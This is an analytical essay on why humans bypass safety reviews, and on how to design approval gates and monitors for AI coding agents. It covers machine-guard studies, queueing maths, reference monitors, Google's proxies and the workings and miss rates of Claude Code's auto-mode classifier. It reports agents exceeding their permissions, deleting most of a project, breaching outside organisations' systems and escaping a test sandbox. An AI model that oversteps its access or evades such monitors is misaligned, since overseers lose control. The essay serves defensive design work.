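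These are estimates by safety staff whom the institute reached at trade fairs, in journals and through social media, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, though they resemble older ones. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and investigated about 200 machines. The experts estimated that around one-third of safety devices were bypassed, according to DGUV's account of the project, which adds that some maintenance was impossible without a bypass. The CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares conformity with European rules, didn't prevent bypassing. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) notes that half of the bypassed machines in the German study carried it.

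Engineers responded by treating the temptation to defeat protective devices as part of the design problem. The international standard for interlocks, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a clause called "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat" and an annex on the subject. DGUV's *MaSeM* developers at the insurers' research institute created the assessment method behind this approach. As DGUV's *A new app* (2018) explains, for each protective device and each task, the assessor asks whether the machine's current operating mode permits the task, whether someone can do it without defeating the device, and what benefit defeating the device would bring. The machine is unsafe if the answer to either of the first two questions is no, and even a minor benefit counts as an incentive to defeat the device.

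A worker who has to watch a cutting tool while adjusting it can't do the job if the closed guard blocks the view, so the designer must change the machine. In *Preventing the defeating of protective devices*, Otto (2019) suggests remedies such as a peephole, a camera, or a setup mode in which the machine runs slowly and only while the worker holds down a control.

A company could apply the same questions to an AI agent's approval gate. If engineers must restart a failed service within five minutes but the only approver takes thirty minutes to respond, they can't restart it in time by the approved route, and the company should expect them to use another route.

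There is less evidence that the assessment reduces bypassing. In *Testing and Improving*, five safety practitioners applied a related tool to 18 machines and 37 activities in four Quebec plants and gave it an overall satisfaction score of 82%. That suggests they found it usable, but it doesn't show that workers stopped bypassing guards afterwards.

### Standing permissions for coding agents

Many users of coding agents leave the review path. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows certain shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% had used bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, or had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

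Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and "another 43%" cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. It isn't entirely clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule exempted almost everything. Otherwise, about half did.

The figures don't show how many of these people broke a rule. Some had the authority to exempt themselves, and some of the sessions in bypass mode probably ran on isolated machines. The 62% includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command and people who never see a prompt. The figures also predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules until the user switches to another mode.

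The growth suggests that many people tire of prompts. Gusto, which Anthropic presents as a satisfied customer, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reaches a similar conclusion from incident reports, and argues that people accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

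That study collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, involving 13 agent tools. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt had told the user too little, with six reports in both groups. Restrictive settings sometimes led users to remove safeguards. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Some tools run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files they can reach. When a command fails there, the tool may offer to rerun it outside, and repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox.

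The study relies on public reports, and people whose agents behaved well had nothing to report. It is therefore better evidence of how people come to remove a protection, such as approvals, than of how often harm follows. In many cases the user's choice was not the only cause. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 of the reports, and weaknesses in the surrounding software contributed to 218.

### How delay builds up

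Review delays grow faster than the reviewer's workload. A reviewer who takes three minutes on average to decide a request can handle 20 an hour. If 16 requests arrive each hour, the reviewer is idle a fifth of the time, yet the average request takes 15 minutes from submission to decision. If 19 arrive, the average rises to an hour.

The reason is that requests come in clusters and some reviews take longer than others. A line forms, and the reviewer can shorten it only with spare capacity, which is four requests an hour in the first case and one in the second. In the simplest model of random arrivals, known as M/M/1, the average time from request to decision is

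W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can decide in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. The share of requests that take longer than t hours is e^(−(μ − λ)t).

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Requests that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | Almost none |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 2% |
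| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 37% |

The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that the reviewer takes requests in order without a break. If every review took exactly three minutes, the averages would fall to 9 minutes at 16 requests an hour and about 32 minutes at 19. Agents would probably raise the averages, since one agent can send ten requests in a burst.

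The model also assumes that nobody gives up, which is its least realistic assumption. If 19 actions an hour need approval but one in ten goes around review, only 17.1 reach the reviewer, and the average time falls from 60 minutes to 21. Because the people who leave shorten the queue for those who stay, a manager who watches only the waiting time will think that things have improved.

More careful review lengthens the queue. Suppose 16 requests arrive each hour. A reviewer who spends three and a half minutes on each instead of three can handle about 17.1 an hour instead of 20, and the average time to a decision rises from 15 minutes to 52.5.

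### When stricter review lets more through

The extra reading may catch more dangerous actions, but the longer wait may drive more people away. To compare the two effects, let b be the share of actions that go around review and c the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions reaching the gate that the reviewer stops. Everything that goes around gets through, and so does whatever the reviewer misses among the rest:

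share of dangerous actions that get through = b + (1 − b)(1 − c)

Suppose staff attempt 1,000 dangerous actions, 10% of them bypass review (b), and the reviewer catches 80% of the rest (c). Then 100 bypass review and the reviewer misses 180 of the other 900, so 280 get through, or 28%. If the company makes review stricter, the catch rate might rise to 95% while the added delay pushes b up to 30%. Then 300 bypass review and the reviewer misses 35 of the other 700, so 335 get through, or 33.5%. The company is worse off, but a report that covers only reviewed actions will show a large improvement, because the reviewer's misses fell from 180 to 35.

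With a catch rate of 95%, the stricter process is better only if b stays below about 24%. At 28%, even a perfect reviewer would bring no improvement. These percentages are invented. The studies of offices, hospitals and factories show that delay and effort make people more likely to leave the process, but they don't measure how many leave for each extra minute of waiting.

The formula assumes that dangerous actions bypass review as often as harmless ones. If people skip review mainly for routine work and still submit anything that worries them, stricter review looks much better. If 30% of all actions bypassed review but only 10% of the dangerous ones did, 14.5% of the dangerous actions would get through. The factory survey suggests that the opposite can happen, since workers defeat guards most often during troubleshooting and setup, when they may be close to moving parts. If half of the dangerous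 actions bypassed review, 52.5% would get through. The formula also assumes that nobody carries out an action after review has refused it and that no other safeguard stops an action that bypasses review.

Bypassing review makes little difference if the reviewer catches almost nothing. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, 86.4% of dangerous actions would get through if every action were reviewed, and 89.8% would if a quarter of actions bypassed review. A developer who calls approval a formality may therefore be partly right, and a company that wants people to stay on the review path has to make review effective as well as quick.

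### Misconduct or bad design

Many people close to the problem see bypassing as misconduct. In the German survey, 81.4% of respondents said that employers should not tolerate defeated safeguards, and 48.8% wanted management to take tougher action. Their experience explains these views, since about a quarter said that a defeated safeguard had already caused an accident in a company they worked for or supervised. A permanently defeated guard can save one person time, but it also endangers colleagues who don't know about it. According to DGUV's account of the 2006 study, those responsible often faced no repercussions.

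Researchers who study workarounds mostly blame design. Koppel and colleagues found none of the nurses' workarounds malicious and argue that, with rare exceptions, following a policy should be easier than working around it. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of 126 employees' reasons for not complying with security policies, points to a perceived conflict between security and productive work. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that developers of AI agents leave nearly all the work of oversight to users while giving them almost none of the means to do it. Punishment is also impractical when a large part of the workforce breaks a rule, because the company can't discipline everyone, and Kirlappos and colleagues point out that unenforced sanctions don't deter.

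The pattern of bypassing suggests that the design of safeguards matters more than workers' carelessness. Respondents report three times as much frequent or permanent bypassing of movable guards as of light barriers and similar devices, and bypassing is concentrated in tasks that the safeguard obstructs. If carelessness were the main cause, bypassing should be about equally common for all safeguards. In the hospitals, changes to the software and to hospital policies reduced several of the workarounds, although the nurses also received more training.

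Management still makes a difference. Where superiors at least sometimes tolerated bypassing safeguards, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, against 22.9% where superiors never did. EUROGIP's *Germany handling of machine safety devices in question* also reports a statistically significant link between tolerance and accidents. Causation may run partly the other way, because badly designed machines give managers more reason to tolerate bypassing. But even if tolerance accounted for the whole difference, ending it would remove less than a third of the bypassing and leave more than a fifth of machines with defeated safeguards.

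Superiors' tolerance seems to matter most for permanent defeats. Respondents estimated that guards were permanently defeated on 10.9% of machines where superiors tolerated it and 5.7% where they didn't, a drop of almost half. For temporary defeats, the figures are about 22% and 17% by subtraction, a drop of less than a quarter. This makes sense if people defeat a guard temporarily because the task requires it, and leave it defeated because nobody makes them restore it.

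A developer may write a standing allow-rule for a coding agent during one tedious afternoon of prompts, and the rule keeps exempting commands from review long afterward. A better design would have removed the developer's reasons for writing it. Redesigning the prompts now would reduce the temptation to write new rules, but someone would still have to find and delete the old ones.

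## Making the reviewed route the only route to action

Better prompts and shorter queues give people fewer reasons to bypass review. Engineers can also remove the means of bypassing it. If only one program can delete customer records, and it requires approval first, neither a developer in a hurry nor an agent whose request was just refused can delete them without approval.

### The reference monitor

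A 1972 report by James Anderson for the US Air Force set out the requirements for such a program. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, but any of them who could write programs might alter the operating system and switch off its controls. The report recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do.

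A reference monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every access attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The USAF report applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. Programs relied on the operating system for input and output, however, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware didn't check every attempt. The operating system didn't qualify as a monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had broken into it more than once.

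The report's rule about exemptions also applies to AI agents. A program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and needs the same protection and scrutiny. For example, a nightly maintenance script that can delete records without approval needs as much scrutiny as the approval check itself.

Computer scientists call the requirement to check everything complete mediation. It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. Remembered approvals are suspect under this rule because someone's authority may have changed since the last check. A related principle, separation of privilege, requires two keys held by different people, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that one person's mistake or dishonesty isn't enough to gain access.

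Much of this early work was about keeping secrets, but a company with a customer database also needs its records to be accurate. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* recounts how David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney made this complaint in April 1987. They proposed a policy based on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. In a well-formed transaction, people change data only through programs that keep it consistent. For example, a bookkeeper can't edit a balance directly, but has to post a matching debit and credit.

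### Taking away the agent's password

Suppose the company with the 40,000 inactive customers rebuilds its system on these principles. It starts by taking the database password away from the agent and giving it to a small separate program, the executor. The agent can now only send the executor a request, such as "delete these customers", and the database accepts deletions only from the executor's account.

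This prevents the agent from finding an administrator's password in a settings file and logging in by itself. The company also has to change the password, since old copies may survive in backups and chat messages. The same measure would have blocked the route the PocketOS agent took with its overly broad token.

Writing and maintaining an operation for every job the agent used to do with ordinary database commands takes considerable work. The executor also becomes an attractive target for intruders, because it has the access that the agent lost.

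The executor needs its own proof that somebody approved the request. If it relied on the agent's word, an agent that misread a reply could report an approval that nobody had given. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, describes one way to supply it. The workflow pauses and sends a token to an approval application, where the reviewer answers. That application holds the credentials needed to resume the workflow, so a false report of approval has no effect. However, the company has another service to run, and all deletions stop whenever that service fails.

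### Tying approval to one action

If a manager's approval is just a "yes", it can remain in effect after circumstances change. The approval should therefore specify the exact operation, the customers on the list and an expiry time, and it should work only once. The approval service can compute a fingerprint of the request, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character. The executor computes the code again before acting and refuses if the two codes differ. These checks prevent anyone from swapping in a longer list after the manager approves a shorter one, or using last month's approval for today's deletion.

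The approval also has to fit the current state of the database, and requiring an exact match causes problems when the data changes during review. Suppose that an average of six of the 40,000 customers return and buy something each hour, at random times. The chance that the list is still correct after t hours is e^(−6t), which is 37% after ten minutes and 5% after half an hour. If the manager took half an hour to decide, the executor would nearly always refuse the approved request.

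A better rule is to delete only customers who are on the approved list and still inactive. The number of customers deleted can then shrink after approval but never grow. The executor should check and delete within a single database transaction, so that no customer can make a purchase between the two steps. The expiry time is still necessary because other facts behind the decision, such as the existence of a recent backup, also go out of date.

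Some approvals are also meant to cover future actions. AWS advises limiting each of these approvals to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, and either excluding riskier operations or asking for confirmation again at set intervals.

The approver must be someone other than the requester. If a developer starts an agent and then approves what it proposes, two accounts appear in the log but only one person has made a decision, so the company should count the developer as the requester. This prevents self-approval, but every request then takes up a colleague's time and adds a wait, which affects compliance.

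Requiring a second person's approval may also provide less protection than it seems to. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Google engineers (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), warns that people may not feel able to refuse a request from a manager or senior colleague, and that an approval system is of little value if they can't say no. It suggests letting approvers refer doubtful cases to a security team afterwards. The chapter also points out that the requester and approver probably use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an intruder who can take over one may be able to take over the other. For very risky operations, it proposes that the requester also confirm the action on a specially secured phone.

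### Closing the routes around the database

The executor controls deletions, but the agent could still copy the customer list to an outside service. The company therefore blocks all outbound traffic from the agent's machine except to approved destinations. Staff have to approve each new destination, and software installations that need one fail until they do. Customer data can still leak through an approved destination, since a site where the agent is allowed to upload code will usually accept that data too.

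A network block is still much stronger than a rule that matches the text of commands, because such a rule can miss a variant, as the rule against "git push" did. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* therefore points administrators to network enforcement, which works however the agent writes the command.

The same limits have to apply to any helper the agent launches, so a helper should get only a subset of its parent's permissions, as Reid and colleagues advise. The agent then cannot delete records by handing the job to a helper with a maintenance account. But some helpers will stop halfway through a job because their parent lacked a permission that nobody foresaw they would need, and the software must track permissions through every handoff.

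A helper's permissions don't show what it did with them. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier reviews the helper's full history of actions when the helper returns its results, because hostile text the helper read while working may have taken control of it. If the classifier finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results. The helper has already acted by then, so this check complements the limits on its authority but can't replace them.

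### Protecting the log and the rules

The executor writes its log to storage where the agent, its developers and the approving manager can't change or delete entries. Editing the log would let someone hide a deletion, though not carry one out. The executor should make one entry before it acts and another afterwards with the number of records deleted, so that a crash halfway through leaves a trace. Investigators can compare these entries with the database's own records.

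This has two drawbacks. If the log storage fails, the executor has to stop work or act without a record. A permanent log can also defeat the purpose of a deletion, because a company that logs the names and addresses of deleted customers still has their data. The log should hold customer numbers and totals instead.

Anyone who can edit the executor's rules can exempt themselves from them, so changes to the rules, the executor's code and the list of approvers also need a second person's approval. Auto mode applies a modest version of this idea to the agent. Under its default rules, the classifier should block attempts to disable logging or change the agent's own permissions. The drawback is that if the gate breaks, the repair has to pass through it too.

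The company also can't completely prevent administrators from bypassing review, because it needs a few people who can change the machine on which everything else runs. But it can require two of them to act together to make such a change.

### How Google restricted its own engineers

Google applied most of these measures to people before anyone had to apply them to AI agents. Its site reliability engineers, who keep services running, used to belong to groups that could change a service and read its user data directly. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, a conference talk, explained the danger with some arithmetic. A service needs about 14 such engineers, so 100 services need 1,400. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage is

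1 − 0.999^14 ≈ 1.4% for one team

1 − 0.999^1,400 ≈ 75% for all the teams

The 0.1% is an assumption, and the calculation treats mistakes as independent. But it shows that a level of care that seems excellent within one team can be inadequate for a large company. A company with thousands of agents has the same problem.

Google responded with Zero Touch Production, a rule that every change to live systems must be made by automation, checked by software beforehand or made through an audited emergency mechanism. Czapiński and Wolafka describe how Google closed the other routes one at a time. First, Google made the system that runs its software accept only programs and settings that colleagues had reviewed. An engineer could still shut a service down or restore an old version with a known security flaw. Google then introduced safe proxies, programs that pass only a limited set of commands from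 the engineer to the live system. These restricted how much user data an engineer could query, but one engineer could still act alone until Google added multi-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve the command.

According to Google, the live systems accept administrative calls only from the proxy, so an engineer can connect directly only in an emergency. To stop a running service, the engineer types the usual command with the proxy's name in front. The proxy logs the request, checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group, waits for someone in a group of leads to approve, runs the command and returns the output. The executor in the database example uses its own authority to carry out a request, but this proxy passes on the engineer's identity, so an intruder would gain less by taking over the proxy.

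By June 2024, according to Google, most staff could no longer open a shell on live machines and type whatever commands they liked. Teams with predictable tasks used narrow interfaces built for those tasks, while teams that couldn't predict their commands used a proxy that ran almost any command once a colleague approved it. Engineers no longer belonged permanently to groups with powerful permissions, but could request membership that typically lasted less than a day.

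For its most sensitive services, Google requires a second person's approval even in an emergency. The one exception is when Google has locked itself out of its own systems. It keeps the keys for that case offline, in tamper-resistant hardware, and records the whole session when someone uses them. Google doesn't have all these controls everywhere, since some services take longer than others to adopt them.

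The proxies would achieve little if an engineer could write a program that reads user data and run it under a service's identity. *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how Google guards against this in Borg, the system that runs software on its machines. After a colleague has reviewed the source code, an isolated build system turns it into a working program and signs a certificate that records the sources and the program's fingerprint. When someone asks Borg to run the program, Borg checks the certificate against the service's policy. It issues the credentials that the program needs to reach other services only if the certificate satisfies that policy.

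Changing the policy requires a reviewed code change. Another process checks at least once a day that running programs still comply with current policy. Programs without access to sensitive data can have looser rules. An emergency flag overrides the check but alerts the security team.

Google runs this check while launching more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). At first it recorded violations without blocking anything, and found that its staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, it now typically starts blocking almost at once. Lees and Chuvakin also recommend that one team control the pathway to live systems, so that its policies cover new projects automatically. A company that adds its gate only after hundreds of agents hold their own passwords will presumably have similar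 problems to fix.

The evidence that these controls work is thin. Google estimates that Zero Touch Production could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Its engineers classified a sample of their reports on past outages and extrapolated the result to the rest. The estimate therefore depends on judgements about what might have happened, made by people who supported the project, and Google doesn't compare outage rates before and after adoption. The estimate also doesn't show how much deliberate misuse the controls prevent. Czapiński and Wolafka add that the savings from fewer outages were significantly higher than the cost of adoption, but they don't give figures.

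Google lists more specific drawbacks. The proxies need constant upkeep, a proxy failure can block everyone, and mistakes in the access policy can cause new errors. Some engineers also resisted the proxies because they wanted to connect directly.

### Sole routes for AI agents in 2026

In 2026 a company can impose rules on its developers' coding agents, but these rules are often enforced at a weaker point than Google's. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains how administrators can override developers' Claude Code settings. One of its example policies turns off bypass mode and makes the software ignore developers' own permission rules. This policy would remove many of the standing exemptions that users create when they tire of prompts.

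However, Claude Code applies these rules in its own software, usually on the developer's machine, whereas Google's live systems refuse direct connections. A developer who has the database password can open a terminal and delete the records without the agent. The managed settings restrict only the agent, so the company has to change the database's permissions to restrict people too.

The settings also have gaps in coverage, so an administrator could easily believe that a rule covers every agent in the company when it covers only some of them. A policy file on an employee's laptop doesn't apply to sessions in Anthropic's cloud. A policy from Anthropic's web console applies to those sessions, but not to Cowork, an agent feature of Claude's desktop app. If a company delivers policies to the same machine by two methods, Claude Code by default uses the policy from the higher-ranked method and ignores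 most of the other without a warning, though a status command lists what it skipped.

AWS's agent service has an option called "return of control", which hands the function call the agent has chosen to the customer's own application instead of running it. The application can show the call to a user, change it or reject it. It can also hold the password the function requires, so the agent never needs it.

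By August 2026 Anthropic had similarly tightened its own infrastructure by blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, reducing the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and introducing automated review of changes to infrastructure code. It also asks outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models to keep the keys to the model's API (the interface through which programs call the model) outside the test environment, so that an agent can't obtain them and use them elsewhere.

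Some of these measures predated the incidents in which Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems. They didn't prevent the incidents, because the tests ran in a third party's environment. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of that environment. Someone had left internet access open by mistake, and the models had been told they had none.

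### Does a sole route guarantee oversight?

The case for all this engineering rests on an argument that sounds almost self-evident:

1. Every route to the action leads through the gate.
2. The approver can tell what each request will do.
3. The gate is available whenever people need it.
4. Whoever approves a request has examined it.

If all four premises are true, someone who understood the action examined it before it happened. But each premise can fail, and better engineering helps with some much more than others.

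Companies can't easily be sure that they know every route. When Anthropic searched its records of internal tests, it found several more configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to harm outside the test environments. OpenAI has disclosed that its models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Testing can't give companies that certainty either. As the USAF report pointed out, if a team of experts tries to break in and fails, the system's security is still unknown, because the result depends on the team's skill.

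The company can make the problem more manageable by listing permissions instead of routes. It can list every account that has permission to delete from the customer database, but not every way someone might reach it. If only the executor's account has that permission, settings files, helpers and hurried developers no longer matter much. The shorter list of remaining risks includes the administrators of the underlying machine, anyone who can restore an old backup over the current data, and flaws in the database software.

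Even so, this works only for systems that the company controls. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can impose controls unilaterally only where it governs every agent involved. If a marketing firm keeps a copy of the customer list and lets its own agents edit it, the company's gate has no effect on that copy.

The more a request leaves open, the harder it is for the approver to tell what it will do. If the manager approves "run Python", the agent can do anything that a Python program can do on that machine. The USAF report similarly observed that the threat from a malicious user depends on how much programming they can do. A user who can only fill in a query form, for example, can do only what the form allows.

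Reading the program before approving it helps, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether running it will delete a record. The reviewer can refuse any program that is hard to understand, but an agent whose main job is writing software would then get little done.

Narrow operations are a better solution where the work allows them. Barrett and colleagues argue that an approver can be much more confident about a request to a small interface with a few well-defined functions. A request to "delete these 412 customers" is easier to judge than a script, provided the executor's code does what the operation's name suggests. But Google's own proxy for unpredictable commands shows that narrow operations can't cover everything, and the approver still has to understand any command they don't cover.

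The approved route works only when the executor, the approval service and the log all work. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three work together 99.7% of the time, which leaves about 26 hours a year when nobody can delete anything by that route. Running several copies of each service reduces this downtime, but the manager's holidays and meetings probably cause longer delays than the software does.

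During those hours the company has to choose between stopping work and letting it proceed unreviewed. AWS recommends normally blocking a request if nobody responds in time. By contrast, if Claude Code can't fetch its centrally managed settings and has no earlier copy, by default it starts without them and displays a warning, although any policy stored on the machine still applies. Administrators can prevent it from starting without them, but then nobody can use it whenever Anthropic's server is unreachable.

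If Google's proxy is down, Czapiński and Wolafka explain, engineers can request temporary membership of the groups that have direct access, which is how everyone worked before the proxies existed. This is a sensible form of emergency access, but it means that a proxy failure can reopen the route the proxy was supposed to close.

Closing bypasses also gives the reviewer more work. In the earlier queue, where one action in ten went around review, closing every bypass without changing anything else would raise the average wait from 21 minutes back to an hour. People will press harder for exemptions, and the reviewer will have a stronger reason to hurry.

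This makes the last premise, that approval means examination, harder to satisfy. It was already the weakest of the four, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and making review the only route doesn't make reviewers read more carefully. A company could close every bypass and still have a reviewer who approves almost everything, though the log would now show an approval for each action.

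The executor can still limit the damage from a careless approval. The company might program it to delete at most 500 customers' records a day and to keep the thirty-day delay before erasing anything permanently. A manager who approves the wrong list without reading it then puts at most 500 customers' records at risk in a day. Because these limits don't depend on the manager's attention, even a company that doubts its reviewers has good reason to build the executor.

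## Deciding which actions reach a human reviewer

When an action can only be taken after review, nobody can avoid a slow reviewer, so review has to be easy enough to use every day. OpenAI came to a similar view while training a model to review code. It accepted slightly more missed faults in return for fewer false alarms, because a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed."

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, based on use inside OpenAI, of how many approvals an agent can require. Of 10,000 actions by Codex, the company's coding agent, 9,280 ran without review inside a sandbox that limited the agent to certain folders and cut off its network access. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone, for a total of 12 hours at a minute each. Some users respond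 by turning the sandbox off, and a "sizable minority" inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python".

A company can reduce reviewers' workload by sorting actions by risk, having people approve plans instead of individual steps, letting an automated reviewer decide, or limiting how many requests each reviewer receives. Most products combine several of these methods.

### Sorting by reversibility and reach

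AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run automatically, but an operator is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The company using the agent writes the tiers into a policy that a gateway enforces before the agent can act.

For the customer database, the sorting might look like this:

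| | Affects a few customers | Affects thousands |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Correct a misspelt name: runs unasked | Mark 40,000 records as deleted, with thirty days to restore them: runs, and the manager gets a notice |
| **Hard to undo** | Email one customer a refund offer: waits for approval | Erase 40,000 records permanently: waits for approval |

The gate also has to count an agent's deletions over time, so that small daily batches don't escape approval.

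Sorting actions into tiers takes little computation and gives the same answer every time, but it depends on correctly identifying what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. A file in the project defines what "clean" removes, so the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate in one project, but deletes the source code and the project's whole history in another. A rule based only on the command's text will put both cases in the same tier.

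A company can also change the system so that fewer actions need approval. For example, delaying a deletion by thirty days makes it reversible during that time. Similarly, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex's automated reviewer, recommends adjusting the sandbox if too many mundane actions need review, for instance by adding a scratch folder, "instead of teaching the reviewer to approve noisy escalations forever."

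Tiers can apply to whole agents too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five, from T0, where the agent can only read and suggest, to T4, where it acts without waiting for approval and software blocks anything outside its limits. A card-fraud model that declines payments within milliseconds is at T4. At T2, a loan agent pauses before every write to the bank's systems. At T3, a trade-surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts itself and asks a person for help with the rest. Hsu and colleagues say the risk at T3 lies in that handoff, which makes sense because the person sees only what the agent passes on.

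### Approving a plan instead of its steps

If the 720 requests in OpenAI's example came from 60 tasks, a reviewer could read 60 plans instead. A plan also shows the combined effect of the steps, which is hard to see when reviewing commands one at a time. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands.

An agent writes its plan before it knows what it will find. A plan to "remove inactive customers" leaves open what should happen to those with unpaid invoices. Unless approval of the plan also sets limits that software can check at each step, it amounts to blanket permission for the task.

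*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for setting limits in advance. The researchers gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling stale jobs and deleting old files. With the original requests, the agents changed things they had no permission to touch in 91 of 384 runs. The researchers then added to each request a statement naming the environment, owner and component that the agent could change. In another 384 runs, none of the agents even proposed an action outside that scope. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. For Qwen Code it rose from 21% to only 49%, partly because the agent's attempts to save notes to a memory file kept failing.

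These statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete. A busy manager will forget things, but a minute spent stating the scope at the start probably still does more good than a minute spent approving the thirtieth command.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated reviewer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in it by default. It sorts actions into three tiers:

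1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run at once. So does anything that the user's own rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, the launch of sub-agents and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

Auto mode suspends user rules that it recognises as too broad, such as rules that grant blanket shell access and wildcard rules for script interpreters or package managers' run commands. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, stay in force.

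The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model reads the session and answers with a single token, "block" or "allow", under an instruction to err towards blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the answer is "block", the model reads the same text again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. This saves money because the second, slower stage runs only on actions the first one flagged.

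The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, and it also withholds tool results because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

The classifier isn't given the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the number in a query or made it up. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. By August 2026, Anthropic had added a few facts to the classifier's input, such as whether a code repository is public and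 whether a command would discard unsaved work.

The classifier checks each action against more than twenty block rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. By default it trusts only the repository the user is working in. It should treat anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion.

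A person learns of the blocks only after three in a row or twenty in a session, when Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it shuts down instead.

These limits are generous if the classifier's mistakes are random. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the chance of three wrong blocks in a row is 0.004³, or about one in 16 million, and twenty wrong blocks would take around 5,000 harmless actions. But the mistakes will cluster, because an agent that is blocked often tries something similar next. A prompt to the user will therefore mean that either the agent is trying to get past a boundary or the classifier keeps misclassifying the same task.

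### Why its miss rates differ so much

In March 2026, Anthropic reported a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real overeager actions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the tool calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. Adding the second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false positives but let through more than twice as many overeager actions as the first stage alone.

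Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, and with a sample that small the true rate could be anywhere between roughly 9% and 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

An independent test in April produced much worse figures. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 maintenance requests for *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which Yang and colleagues later reused. The requests varied in how precisely they named their targets, how many things they might affect and whether they concerned a live system. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the answer key allowed, and auto mode let 115 of those 142 through.

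| Test of auto mode | Actions it should have blocked | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, plainly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | Not given |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier saw | 91 | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 | 54% | 37% |
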